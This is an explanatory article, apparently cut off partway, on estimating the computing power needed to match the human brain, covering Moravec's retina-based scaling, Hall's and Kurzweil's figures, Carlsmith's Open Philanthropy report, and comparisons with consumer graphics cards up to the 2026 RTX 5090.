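# Estimating human-equivalent computing power from brain mass and computational efficiency

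## What human-equivalent computing power means

Human-equivalent computing power is the computing speed sufficient to run a program that performs cognitive tasks as well and as fast as a human. Measuring it directly would require such a program, written to use as little computing as possible, so researchers infer it from the brain instead. Many start with a piece of nervous tissue whose work a program can already do, note how much computing the program uses, and scale up to the whole brain. Their estimates range from the power of a 1990s home computer to that of thousands of modern graphics processors, which leaves open whether an ordinary PC running the best possible code could think as well as a person.

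Forecasters estimate human-equivalent computing power because it bears on when machines will match people. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster computers, and he predicted that cheap machines would reach the required speed in the 2020s. Part of his evidence, given in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), was that the power available to individual AI programs stalled at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, because researchers moved to cheaper computers as fast as computers improved. By 1997 programs had several hundred MIPS, and machines were recognising speech and driving themselves across the country. In a published exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that ability need not follow computing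 power in fields where researchers lack knowledge. If he is right, forecasters can use a hardware estimate to predict when computers will be fast enough, but not when the program will be written.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with a different use in mind. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was using brain-based figures to estimate when developers could afford to train various kinds of AI, since the computing power needed to run a program affects how much is needed to train it. Others want to know how weak a computer must be to be safe. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* looks for a machine that could not run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human's breadth of ability. It counts the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, as too weak, since its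 64 kibibytes of memory cannot hold a typical vocabulary of 20,000 words without compression.

### What counts as equivalent

A program can match a person's results without working like a brain internally. Carlsmith treats a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as an average referee's. Simulating a brain is a different project, and the computing power required depends on how detailed the simulation is. Carlsmith reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study of brain emulation, gave estimates ranging from 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) for a model of neuron populations to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of single molecules.

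Estimates of human-equivalent computing power are meant to capture the speed a computer would need for the things people do well, rather than for matching people at arithmetic. In a 2009 article for the Foresight Institute that reprints part of his book *Beyond AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall rated a person with pencil and paper at about a hundredth of an operation per second. A home computer of 1995 was about three billion times faster at arithmetic but still could not hold a conversation.

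Evidence from the brain shows, at best, how much computing power is enough to match it, and the minimum may be far lower. Carlsmith compares this to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one. Counting that bridge's bricks can show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better design could use. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. Neither estimate rules out a program that could do it on an old PC. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to him that the brain could also be evidence of the minimum. For at least some tasks, Christiano expected the brain's methods to be close to maximally efficient and to use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. If it is true, no program could do those tasks with far less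 computing power.

Running compute, the computing speed needed to use a finished program, is also separate from the total computation used to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations per image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) considered only running compute. He assumed that someone already knew how to build a human-level AGI and had spent a few years making it more efficient, and he gave a 75% probability that a high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run it. Even if he is right, training the AGI could still require a data centre.

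"Efficiency" can mean two things here. Algorithmic efficiency is how much task performance a program gets from each operation, whereas energy efficiency is how many operations a machine or brain performs per joule. A PC can waste a great deal of energy and still be fast enough. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes calculated that a chip using 1,000 times as much power as the brain would use about $2 of electricity an hour, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Jacob Cannell, who disputes much else in Byrnes's estimate, agrees that the energy hardly matters. In a comment under his own essay, *Brain Efficiency*, he assumed that each running copy of a brain-sized model would need about a kilowatt of graphics processors, a small cost compared with a human wage, and named knowledge of the brain's algorithms as what researchers lack.

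### Units and brain facts

Older estimates use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Newer ones use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. These operations are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. There is no fixed conversion between the two units, because some instructions only move data and others perform several arithmetic steps at once. For estimates meant to be right to within a factor of ten, writers usually treat one instruction as one operation, so 1 MIPS is 10^6 operations per second. For example, the computer scientist Ryan Adams (2013), in *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, restated Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina as one gigaFLOP/s, or 10^9 FLOP/s.

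Neither unit measures memory or how fast data moves. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, and he warns against concluding from a FLOP/s figure alone that a particular machine would be sufficient.

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms. Carlsmith's notes cite a range of 1,017 to 2,021 grams among individuals, a twofold difference that is negligible in estimates this rough. In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues counted an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of adult men, along with nearly as many other cells. The neurons meet at junctions called synapses. Carlsmith (2020) puts the total number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15 in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. The brain runs on about 20 watts. An error in one of these figures can carry directly into an estimate. Adams assumed a billion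 neurons in one of his two calculations and got 10^15 FLOP/s, but the measured count would make that result 86 times larger.

### Three computers on one scale

Moravec put personal computers at 30 MIPS in 1995, which is 3 × 10^7 operations per second. The nearest rating for a 2008 PC is Hall's 2007 figure of roughly 10^11 for a top-end machine with several processor cores. The two men measured independently, but their figures are consistent with Moravec's 1998 statement that computing power was doubling every year, since twelve doublings from 30 MIPS give about 1.2 × 10^11 operations per second in 2007. Hall's rating excludes the graphics card, a separate processor that performs many simple calculations in parallel. He noted that by 2009, cards at around $500 delivered a couple of teraflops (2 × 10^12 FLOP/s), about twenty times his figure for the PC.

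In a high-end PC of 2026, the graphics card supplies nearly all the speed. The natural choice of card is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at $1,999, according to VGC's *Nvidia has reportedly stopped producing RTX 5090 cards* (2026). Nvidia has since denied stopping production. The card remains its consumer flagship, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* relays a leaker's claim that the next generation will not arrive before 2028. Shortages have raised prices, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* found third-party sellers on Amazon asking about $8,500.

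Nvidia lists the card's peak speed on 32-bit numbers as 104.8 teraflops, or about 10^14 FLOP/s. The chip's matrix units peak at 1,676 teraflops, or 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Nvidia also advertises double that speed for programs in which the chip can skip multiplications by zero. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, reads it at 1,792 gigabytes per second and draws up to 575 watts, nearly thirty times what the brain uses.

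Few programs reach such peaks. Cannell made this objection to Byrnes, who had used the peak speed of the RTX 5090's predecessor. Cannell wrote that the card gets near its top speeds only when it multiplies large, dense matrices. A program that fetches about a byte from memory for every operation is limited by the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can fetch per second. On the RTX 5090, such a program would run at about 1.8 × 10^12 operations per second, nearly sixty times slower than the 32-bit peak. The rating of a 2026 PC therefore spans three orders of magnitude, depending on the program.

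### A formula for the estimates

Estimates that start from a piece of tissue, or from a smaller brain, fit a single formula, though their authors do not write it this way:

C = C_ref × (M / M_ref)^a ÷ s

Here C is the human-equivalent computing power and M is the mass of the human brain. C_ref and M_ref are the computing power and mass of a reference tissue, such as a retina or a rat's brain. The scaling exponent a sets how steeply computing power rises with mass. The savings factor s is the number of operations estimated from the brain divided by the number that efficient code needs. Moravec got his best-known figure, 100 million MIPS or 10^14 operations per second, by taking 1,000 MIPS for the retina and a brain 100,000 times larger, with a and s both equal to 1.

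A researcher can estimate C_ref from the computing power needed to run a program that does the same job as the tissue (a functional estimate) or to model its neurons and synapses (a mechanistic estimate). The functional method assumes that the program does the whole job, not just the part that engineers found useful, while the mechanistic method assumes that the model includes every detail that affects the result.

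Dividing one mass by another assumes that mass is a fair measure of how much computation a tissue does. The number of neurons, the number of synapses or energy use might be a better measure. The choice matters a good deal, because Carlsmith finds that different measures give factors from 10^3 to 10^6 for scaling up from the retina to the brain.

With a = 1, each gram of the large brain does as much computing as each gram of the reference tissue. A lower exponent means that larger brains do less computing per gram. When the mass ratio is 100,000, lowering a from 1 to 0.75 reduces the multiplier from 100,000 to about 5,600, which cuts the estimate by a factor of 18. When the ratio is only 10, the same change cuts the estimate by less than a factor of two. The estimate therefore depends much less on a when it starts from a large piece of brain than when it starts from a small one.

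The hardest term to estimate is s. If s is 1, the best code needs as many operations as the brain-based estimate. If s is 100, it needs a hundredth as many, and if s is below 1, the estimate was too low. The value of s also depends on where C_ref came from. If C_ref is based on an efficient program, it already includes part of the saving, and s should cover only what better code could still save. Applying a large s to a functional estimate therefore risks counting the same saving twice. Small programs offer some evidence about s, but Hall thought it too early to optimise anything for general intelligence because in 2007 there was no working algorithm to improve.

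### Hall's three levels

Hall described the disagreement using three levels of computing power, each named after someone whose view it represents. The highest, 10^16 operations per second, is named after the futurist Ray Kurzweil. It is based on the number of neurons, their connections and their firing rates, and assumes that AI will have to copy the brain at a fairly low level. Moravec's level, 10^13.5, is based on programs that do the same work as parts of the brain. Its exponent is halfway between those of the two figures in his books. Hall named the lowest level after Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who insisted that existing computers were fast enough. He set it at 10^11 because that was the speed of a top-end PC at the time, not because he had calculated it, so the figure would have been higher in a later book.

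The estimates differ mainly in how much they allow for better code. If Kurzweil's figure is the computing power needed to do everything the way the brain does, Moravec's implies that better code can reduce it by a factor of about 300, and Minsky's by a factor of 100,000. KurzweilAI's *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006) explains the gap between Kurzweil and Moravec similarly. It calls their figures consistent because Moravec's involve modelling cognitive functions at a higher level and Kurzweil's involve a more detailed simulation. This explains why the figures differ, but not which of the two a working program would need.

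| Computer | Peak operations per second | Share of Minsky's level (10^11) | Share of Moravec's level (10^13.5) | Share of Kurzweil's level (10^16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer, 1995 | 3 × 10^7 | 1/3,300 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/330,000,000 |
| Top-end PC, 2007–08, without graphics card | 10^11 | 1 | 1/300 | 1/100,000 |
| High-end PC, 2026, 32-bit numbers | 10^14 | 1,000 | 3 | 1/95 |
| High-end PC, 2026, 4-bit numbers | 1.7 × 10^15 | 17,000 | 50 | 1/6 |

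Hall's best guess was Moravec's level, which he expected a $1,000 machine to reach around 2020. Graphics cards improved faster than he forecast. At the prices he quoted in 2009, sixteen cards for about $8,000 would have been enough on paper, and a single RTX 5090 now has three times the required peak speed for roughly the same money. Kurzweil's level has proved harder to reach. Hall expected computers to become about 300 times faster per decade at a constant price. At that rate, a 2026 PC would perform nearly 6 × 10^15 operations per second. The RTX 5090 falls short of that by a factor of more than 50 on 32-bit numbers and three or four on 4-bit numbers, and it costs several times as much as an ordinary PC.

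## Scaling up from the retina by mass

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than almost any other neural tissue, and by the 1990s robot vision programs were doing similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, put the human retina at about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Each fibre carries information about one small patch of the image, mainly how brightness differs between neighbouring points or from one moment to the next, which robot vision researchers would call edge and motion detection.

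### The calculation

Moravec took the retina to process about ten images a second, each of a million points. In his experience, a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina therefore takes:

1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling the retina's computing power by that factor gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

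The rate of ten images a second is a judgement about eyesight. Carlsmith explains that people stop seeing separate images at about that rate, although they still notice a light flickering at up to 50 flashes a second. A program that had to process 50 images a second would need five times as much computing power.

Ten years later, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec used weight instead of volume. He counted only the retina's image-processing circuitry, which takes up 0.1 mm of its 0.5 mm thickness. Most of the rest is light-sensing cells, which a robot's camera replaces. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of circuitry. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

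The retina's weight is uncertain. Carlsmith's notes cite the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who put it at 0.4 grams, twenty times Moravec's figure. At that weight, the brain is about 4,000 times heavier than the retina, and the estimate falls to 4 × 10^12 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over 25 years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the early 1970s he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got roughly 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children*, he estimated the retina at 10^9, the same figure he used later, and multiplied by the ratio of neurons in the brain to those in the retina to get 10^13. For his next book, *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those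 in the retina, and this change alone raised the estimate to 10^14.

### Moravec's cross-checks

Moravec tested his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second to match it. Moravec rounded this to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The rating applies only to chess, because Deep Blue relied on 256 chips that could only play chess. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), its general-purpose processors ran at about 1,000 MIPS.

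He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make him and Deep Blue evenly matched in computing power as well as in skill. But nobody has measured that efficiency. If the brain could perform 10^13 instructions per second, Kasparov's efficiency would be about a third, and if it could perform 10^16, about one in 3,000. Neither efficiency is obviously wrong, so we can't use the match to choose between these estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith also doubts that the neural effort people put into board games reveals much about the computing the games require. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many nerve impulses, yet a computer does it in a single operation, and the brain didn't evolve for arithmetic or board games. Later chess programs also play better on the same hardware, so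 playing at Kasparov's level doesn't always require Deep Blue's speed.

Moravec also divided his total of 10^14 instructions per second among the brain's 100 billion neurons, which gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He did not consider this a problem, because the programs he had in mind would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together rather than simulate each neuron, and each group would have a million instructions per second.

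His retina figure already works this way. It allows only ten instructions per second for each of the retina's 100 million neurons, far too few to model any of them, yet a program limited to that total can still find the edges in an image. There is some evidence that groups of neurons elsewhere also do something simpler than their numbers suggest. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, said that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single variable, probably because one noisy neuron cannot do so reliably. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Wärnberg and Kumar, who suggest that about ten variables describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. This makes it more plausible that groups of neurons could be replaced with programs that need little computation, though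 producing those ten variables could still take a lot.

An estimate that starts from a whole working organ can also include mechanisms that haven't been identified. Paul Hughes, a commenter on Moravec's 1998 paper, argued that protein filaments inside neurons might take part in computation and raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had compared the retina's total output with a program's, so his figure already covered every mechanism that contributes to the output. This holds as long as the program produces the same output as the retina.

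### Whether the program does the retina's whole job

Carlsmith lists several things the retina does besides detecting edges and motion. Its cells respond ahead of a moving object, signal when an expected flash fails to appear, adjust to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, and help suppress vision while the eye jumps. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate, so the doubt is about how much computation the functions missing from those figures would add.

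Neural networks that predict the retina's output offer one way to find out. Stephen Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford, and his colleagues trained one on recordings from salamander ganglion cells responding to natural scenes. A retina's responses vary even when it sees the same scene again. The network's predictions correlated with the retina's responses 85–90% as well as responses to repeated showings correlated with one another.

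In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020), Baccus explained what the network costs to run. Its input is a patch of 50 × 50 pixels over 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds each. In the first of its three layers, each unit multiplies a 15 × 15 patch at all 40 time steps by a set of weights and adds up the products. The operations for each new time step are:

- Layer 1: (40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1) × 36 × 36 units × 8 channels = 187 million
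- Layer 2: (8 × 11 × 11 × 2 + 1) × 26 × 26 units × 8 channels = 10.5 million
- Layer 3: 8 × 26 × 26 × 2 = about 11,000 for one ganglion cell

With 100 time steps a second, the total is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, twenty times what Moravec estimated for the entire retina. Most of that computation is shared between cells, since predicting more cells adds work only in the last layer. For 2,500 cells, one per input pixel, the total rises to only 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

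Carlsmith used the 2,500-cell version, which requires about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, and multiplied by a million ganglion cells to get 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina. He made a similar calculation for a network that Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017. That network uses about 100,000 operations per 0.83-millisecond step. He was unsure how the computation required would grow with more cells, so he assumed a separate network for each cell and got 10^14 FLOP/s.

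These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. For Baccus's network, a factor of ten comes from updating 100 times a second instead of ten. The rest comes from using about 90,000 operations per cell at each update, compared with Moravec's 100.

Part of the gap arises because the networks predict when individual cells will fire, which is harder than extracting the same kind of information from the image, as Moravec's program does. Carlsmith also suspects that the networks use far more computing than the retina's job needs, because the amount depends on design choices, such as the size of the input, that nobody has shown to be necessary. He would be surprised if the functions Moravec left out multiplied the computing required by 10,000 or more. He also points to EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Processing ten images a second, it uses about 10^10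 FLOP/s, roughly half as much as Baccus's network. Yet it takes in colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, twenty times as many as Baccus's network, and must detect edges as an early step in recognising what the images show.

Researchers who model retinas also expect the task to require fairly little computation. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that a fairly small network would probably be enough, and that adding some of the retina's own nonlinear mechanisms could make his models simpler. He expected a full model to need roughly one simple unit per cell, or one for every two or three cells. Meister thought that even one simple model neuron per cell was an extreme case, because the retina's circuitry is so regular that a program can treat whole populations of cells together. But neither had a finished model from which to measure the computation required. Baccus's group had barely tested its model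 in dim light and had not yet checked whether the network reproduced correlations between cells. Baccus also warned that a model could score well on average and still miss something important, such as a tiger in the bushes.

Sarpeshkar's estimate for the retina, which Carlsmith cites in a note, falls between the extremes. He assumed at least one multiplication per synapse, twelve times a second, and got at least 10^10 FLOP/s. Moravec's program leaves out enough that a retina figure ten times his would be easy to believe. The network figures are much weaker evidence for a figure 10,000 times his, since their builders were trying to predict firing accurately, not to minimize operations.

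### Whether the retina is typical tissue

Moravec's estimate is too high if a gram of retina does more computing than a gram of brain, and too low if it does less. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg raised this problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He called the retina highly optimised and fairly uniform. He added that it has to be flat to work, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might have much more computing power.

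Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a program to compare it with. He thought the error could go either way. Vision matters so much to survival, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into average brain tissue. But the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs to evolve there.

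In the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, Hall thought that scaling up from the retina probably overestimates the brain's computing power. He said that the retina is probably highly optimised for its job, does not learn and, unlike the brain, does not consist mainly of bundles of wiring. He therefore treated Moravec's 100 trillion operations per second as a reasonable upper bound and guessed that human-level thought needs between 10 and 100 trillion. He did not expect the figure to be much lower, because large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, so evolution would not have kept them unless the extra computing was useful.

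Two of Hall's reasons support the reduction. If much of the brain's mass is wiring, that mass carries signals but does little computing, and if the retina is unusually optimised, an average gram of brain does less computing than a gram of retina. But the retina's lack of learning is a reason to raise the estimate, because a program that matched the brain would also need computing power to change its connections. Later in the same article, Hall wrote that learning new concepts is what requires the brain's "extravagant computing resources". Carlsmith singles out the retina's low capacity for change as a reason scaling up from it could give too low a figure. The factor of ten is Hall's judgement, and he did not derive it from any measurement of wiring or optimisation.

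The retina specialists were more comfortable with the comparison than Sandberg was. Meister told Open Philanthropy that the retina is not particularly simple, since it probably has a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. He was sympathetic to scaling up from it to set an upper limit. When asked whether cortical neurons need about as much computing to model as retinal neurons, Baccus said "maybe", and he thought a comparison by volume might work. He noted that many computations once attributed to the cortex happen first in the retina.

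Baccus's main worry was feedback. Signals in the retina flow almost entirely in one direction, whereas regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another. This feedback could make timing matter to within a millisecond, but his models average over ten milliseconds. Running the same kind of model in one-millisecond steps would take about ten times as much computing, although Baccus expected that programmers could track timing in some simpler way.

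### Mass, neurons or synapses

Even if the retina is typical, the meaning of "100,000 times larger" depends on how size is measured. Moravec defended volume and mass on evolutionary grounds. He argued that two small neurons use about as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favour the most computing per cubic millimetre, regardless of the number of cells. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

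Sandberg objected that tissues with different structures cannot be compared by volume, and he preferred to count neurons. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling up by that ratio gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS for the brain, which is one or two orders of magnitude below Moravec's estimate of 100 million. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small by that amount.

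Carlsmith applied each measure to Moravec's figure for the retina and to the two based on neural networks:

| Measure | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From Baccus's network, 10^13 | From Batty's network, 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
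| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second is at the top of the range for scaling by mass, and above the results for scaling by neuron count or energy use. Energy is relevant because Moravec's own argument appeals to how much of it tissue uses. The retina uses a lot of energy for its size, so by that measure the brain is equivalent to about 4,000 retinas, and human-equivalent computing power is 4 × 10^12 operations per second. If we accept 10^9 for the retina, most of the choices Moravec could have made differently would have lowered his estimate. Scaling by synapse count would have raised it, and many neuroscientists would consider synapses the most natural unit of computation in the brain.

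### Whether the code is efficient

The figure of 100 instructions per detection assumes good but not necessarily optimal code. Moravec wrote in 2008 that efficient software needs "at least" that many, based on his long experience with robot vision, not on a published test. The estimate for the whole brain is proportional to this figure, so if a program needed only 20 instructions per detection, the estimate would fall to 2 × 10^13 instructions per second.

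Scaling up also assumes that good code reduces the computation needed as much for the rest of the brain as it does for the retina. The retina may be an unusually favourable case because it performs nearly the same operation at a million points, so a programmer can write one short routine and repeat it. If the parts of the brain that handle language or planning are less repetitive, a program might need more operations per gram to replace them. Meister, however, expected human-level AI to use methods suited to silicon, which does not have to work around noisy synapses, and to need less computing than scaling up from the retina suggests. Neither view has been tested for the whole brain, because nobody has written the programs.

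### Starting from the visual cortex

A piece of brain larger than the retina would require less scaling up. Carlsmith tried the visual cortex, which he put very roughly at 1–10% of the brain's neurons, and compared it with image-recognition programs. Some evidence suggests that the two do related work. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues found that features learned by an image classifier accounted for about half of the explainable variation in how neurons fired in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex. Units in such classifiers also respond to lines, edges and curves, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

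He started with EfficientNet-B2, which needs 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten images a second, about the rate at which people can recognise them. He then needed two unknown quantities, the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes into classifying images and how much more computing the program would need to classify them as well as a person does. Classifiers of the time sorted images into 1,000 categories, while people can probably recognise more than 10,000, and the accuracy of some classifiers fell by 40–45 percentage points on photographs designed to be less predictable.

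| Case | Share of visual capacity used | Extra computing for human-level results | Whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s |
| High | 1% of V1 | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

In the middle case, human-level classification takes 10^12 FLOP/s and uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain would need between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up". He compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a question that may have no sensible answer. The visual cortex also does much more than classify. In mice, V1 responds to the animal's own movements and to where the animal believes it is in a maze.

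Researchers can say fairly precisely what the retina does, but they have to multiply its computing power by thousands or more to estimate that of the whole brain. Starting from the visual cortex requires a much smaller multiplier, but researchers cannot say how much of the visual cortex's work the program has replaced. Carlsmith gives both methods less weight than estimates based on neurons and synapses. He treats the visual cortex estimate as weak evidence that 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his range from those other estimates, is not far too low. A figure well above that would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computing needed to do the work of 1% of V1.

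### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's forecast depended on price as well as speed. In 1998 he argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do, so machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. His forecast for the 2020s assumed that computing power would keep doubling every year, giving home computers 100 million MIPS before 2030.

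By 2008 he was less optimistic. Personal computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS, and he wrote that closing the remaining 10,000-fold gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which meant 2028 to 2038. Scientific American printed this forecast in 2008, according to an editor's note on *Rise of the Robots* (2008), though writers often date it to 2009.

The date slipped because computers improved more slowly than he had expected, as his example laptops show. The 1999 version of *Rise of the Robots* cited a $1,600 Apple iBook with more than 500 MIPS, and the 2008 version cited a $1,099 MacBook with about 10,000 MIPS. A twentyfold gain in nine years is one doubling about every two years, half the pace he had counted on. At that pace, another 10,000-fold gain would take about 27 years.

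Hall estimated that a complete system built around graphics cards cost about $2,500 per trillion operations per second, already providing more than 40 times the MacBook's speed per dollar. His range of 10 to 100 trillion operations per second would have cost $25,000 to $250,000, and he expected that to fall to a few thousand dollars at most by 2020. Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, found no evidence of the slowdown that Moravec described. She converted his 100 million MIPS to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using a relationship between the two units that Sandberg and Bostrom had measured across many computers, and calculated that this much computing cost about $3 an hour.

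The date when a $1,000 to $2,000 device first reached Moravec's level depends on the conversion. If one instruction counts as one operation on 32-bit numbers, the date is January 2025, when Nvidia released the RTX 5090. The RTX 4090, released in October 2022 at $1,599, fell just short at about 83 teraflops. With Grace's conversion, the RTX 3090 was fast enough in September 2020, at $1,499 and about 36 teraflops. Counting 16-bit matrix arithmetic moves the date back to 2018, when the RTX 2080 Ti passed 100 teraflops at a list price of about $1,000. That kind of arithmetic is the least like the general-purpose instructions Moravec had in mind, so 2020 and 2025 are the better answers. Both fall in the decade he named in 1998 and are earlier than his revised forecast.

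These dates rest on peak speeds and list prices. Still, Moravec said in 2008 that if computing power was what machines lacked, they should come to match people as it grew. Otherwise, researchers would find human skills that robots could not acquire even with enough power to match the whole brain. No home computer yet runs a program that can do everything a person can. Either the right program is still missing, as Hanson's objection would suggest, or 10^14 operations per second is too low.

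## Counting neurons and synapses instead

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second is too low if his vision routines leave out much of what nervous tissue does. To guard against this, some researchers add up the computation needed to model the brain's components. Nobody knows yet which components a program could ignore, so on this view a safe estimate includes every one that might matter. Stephen Larson, who works on the nematode simulation project OpenWorm, told Carlsmith that people should focus on the most conservative figures until it is clear how far a model can simplify the biology.

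The worm gives some reason for caution. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Larson said in 2020 that no model captured even half of its behaviour. Computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle, though, so the failure is better evidence of how little anyone knows about neurons than of how much computing they need.

Even a cautious estimate can leave out most of a cell's chemistry. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that produces the same outgoing signals from the same incoming ones would therefore do the cell's job. His mechanistic estimate adds up the computing needed to pass on impulses, decide when each neuron fires, learn, and handle the brain's other kinds of signal.

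### Kurzweil's count

The figure behind Hall's highest level comes from a simpler count. In a 1999 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Kurzweil gave each neuron an average of 1,000 connections, which makes 10^14 in all, and assumed that every connection performs 200 calculations a second:

10^14 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

When Kurzweil repeated the count in 2005, he used a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows a connection at most 200 signals a second. That rate is closer to a maximum than an average, because most neurons in a living brain fire far less often, perhaps once a second or less. At one impulse a second, Kurzweil's total amounts to 200 calculations per impulse. That might be a reasonable allowance, but he did not justify it that way.

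In 2005 he also gave an upper bound of 10^19 for simulating a particular person's personality. He allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to cover interactions in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. His estimates from working programs were much lower. A model of how the brain locates sounds gave him 10^14, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave 10^15. The cerebellum program used 10^8 calculations a second for 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 per neuron, which he multiplied by 10^11 neurons.

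Carlsmith lists nine counts of this type, with results from 10^12 to 10^17. They differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate they assume. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, for instance, multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second to get 10^16. Because all nine use the same method, they could all be wrong for the same reason, so their rough agreement is little evidence that the method works.

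### Carlsmith's range, term by term

Carlsmith multiplies three terms:

| Term | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Impulses per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

The number of synapses is uncertain because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates range from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron.

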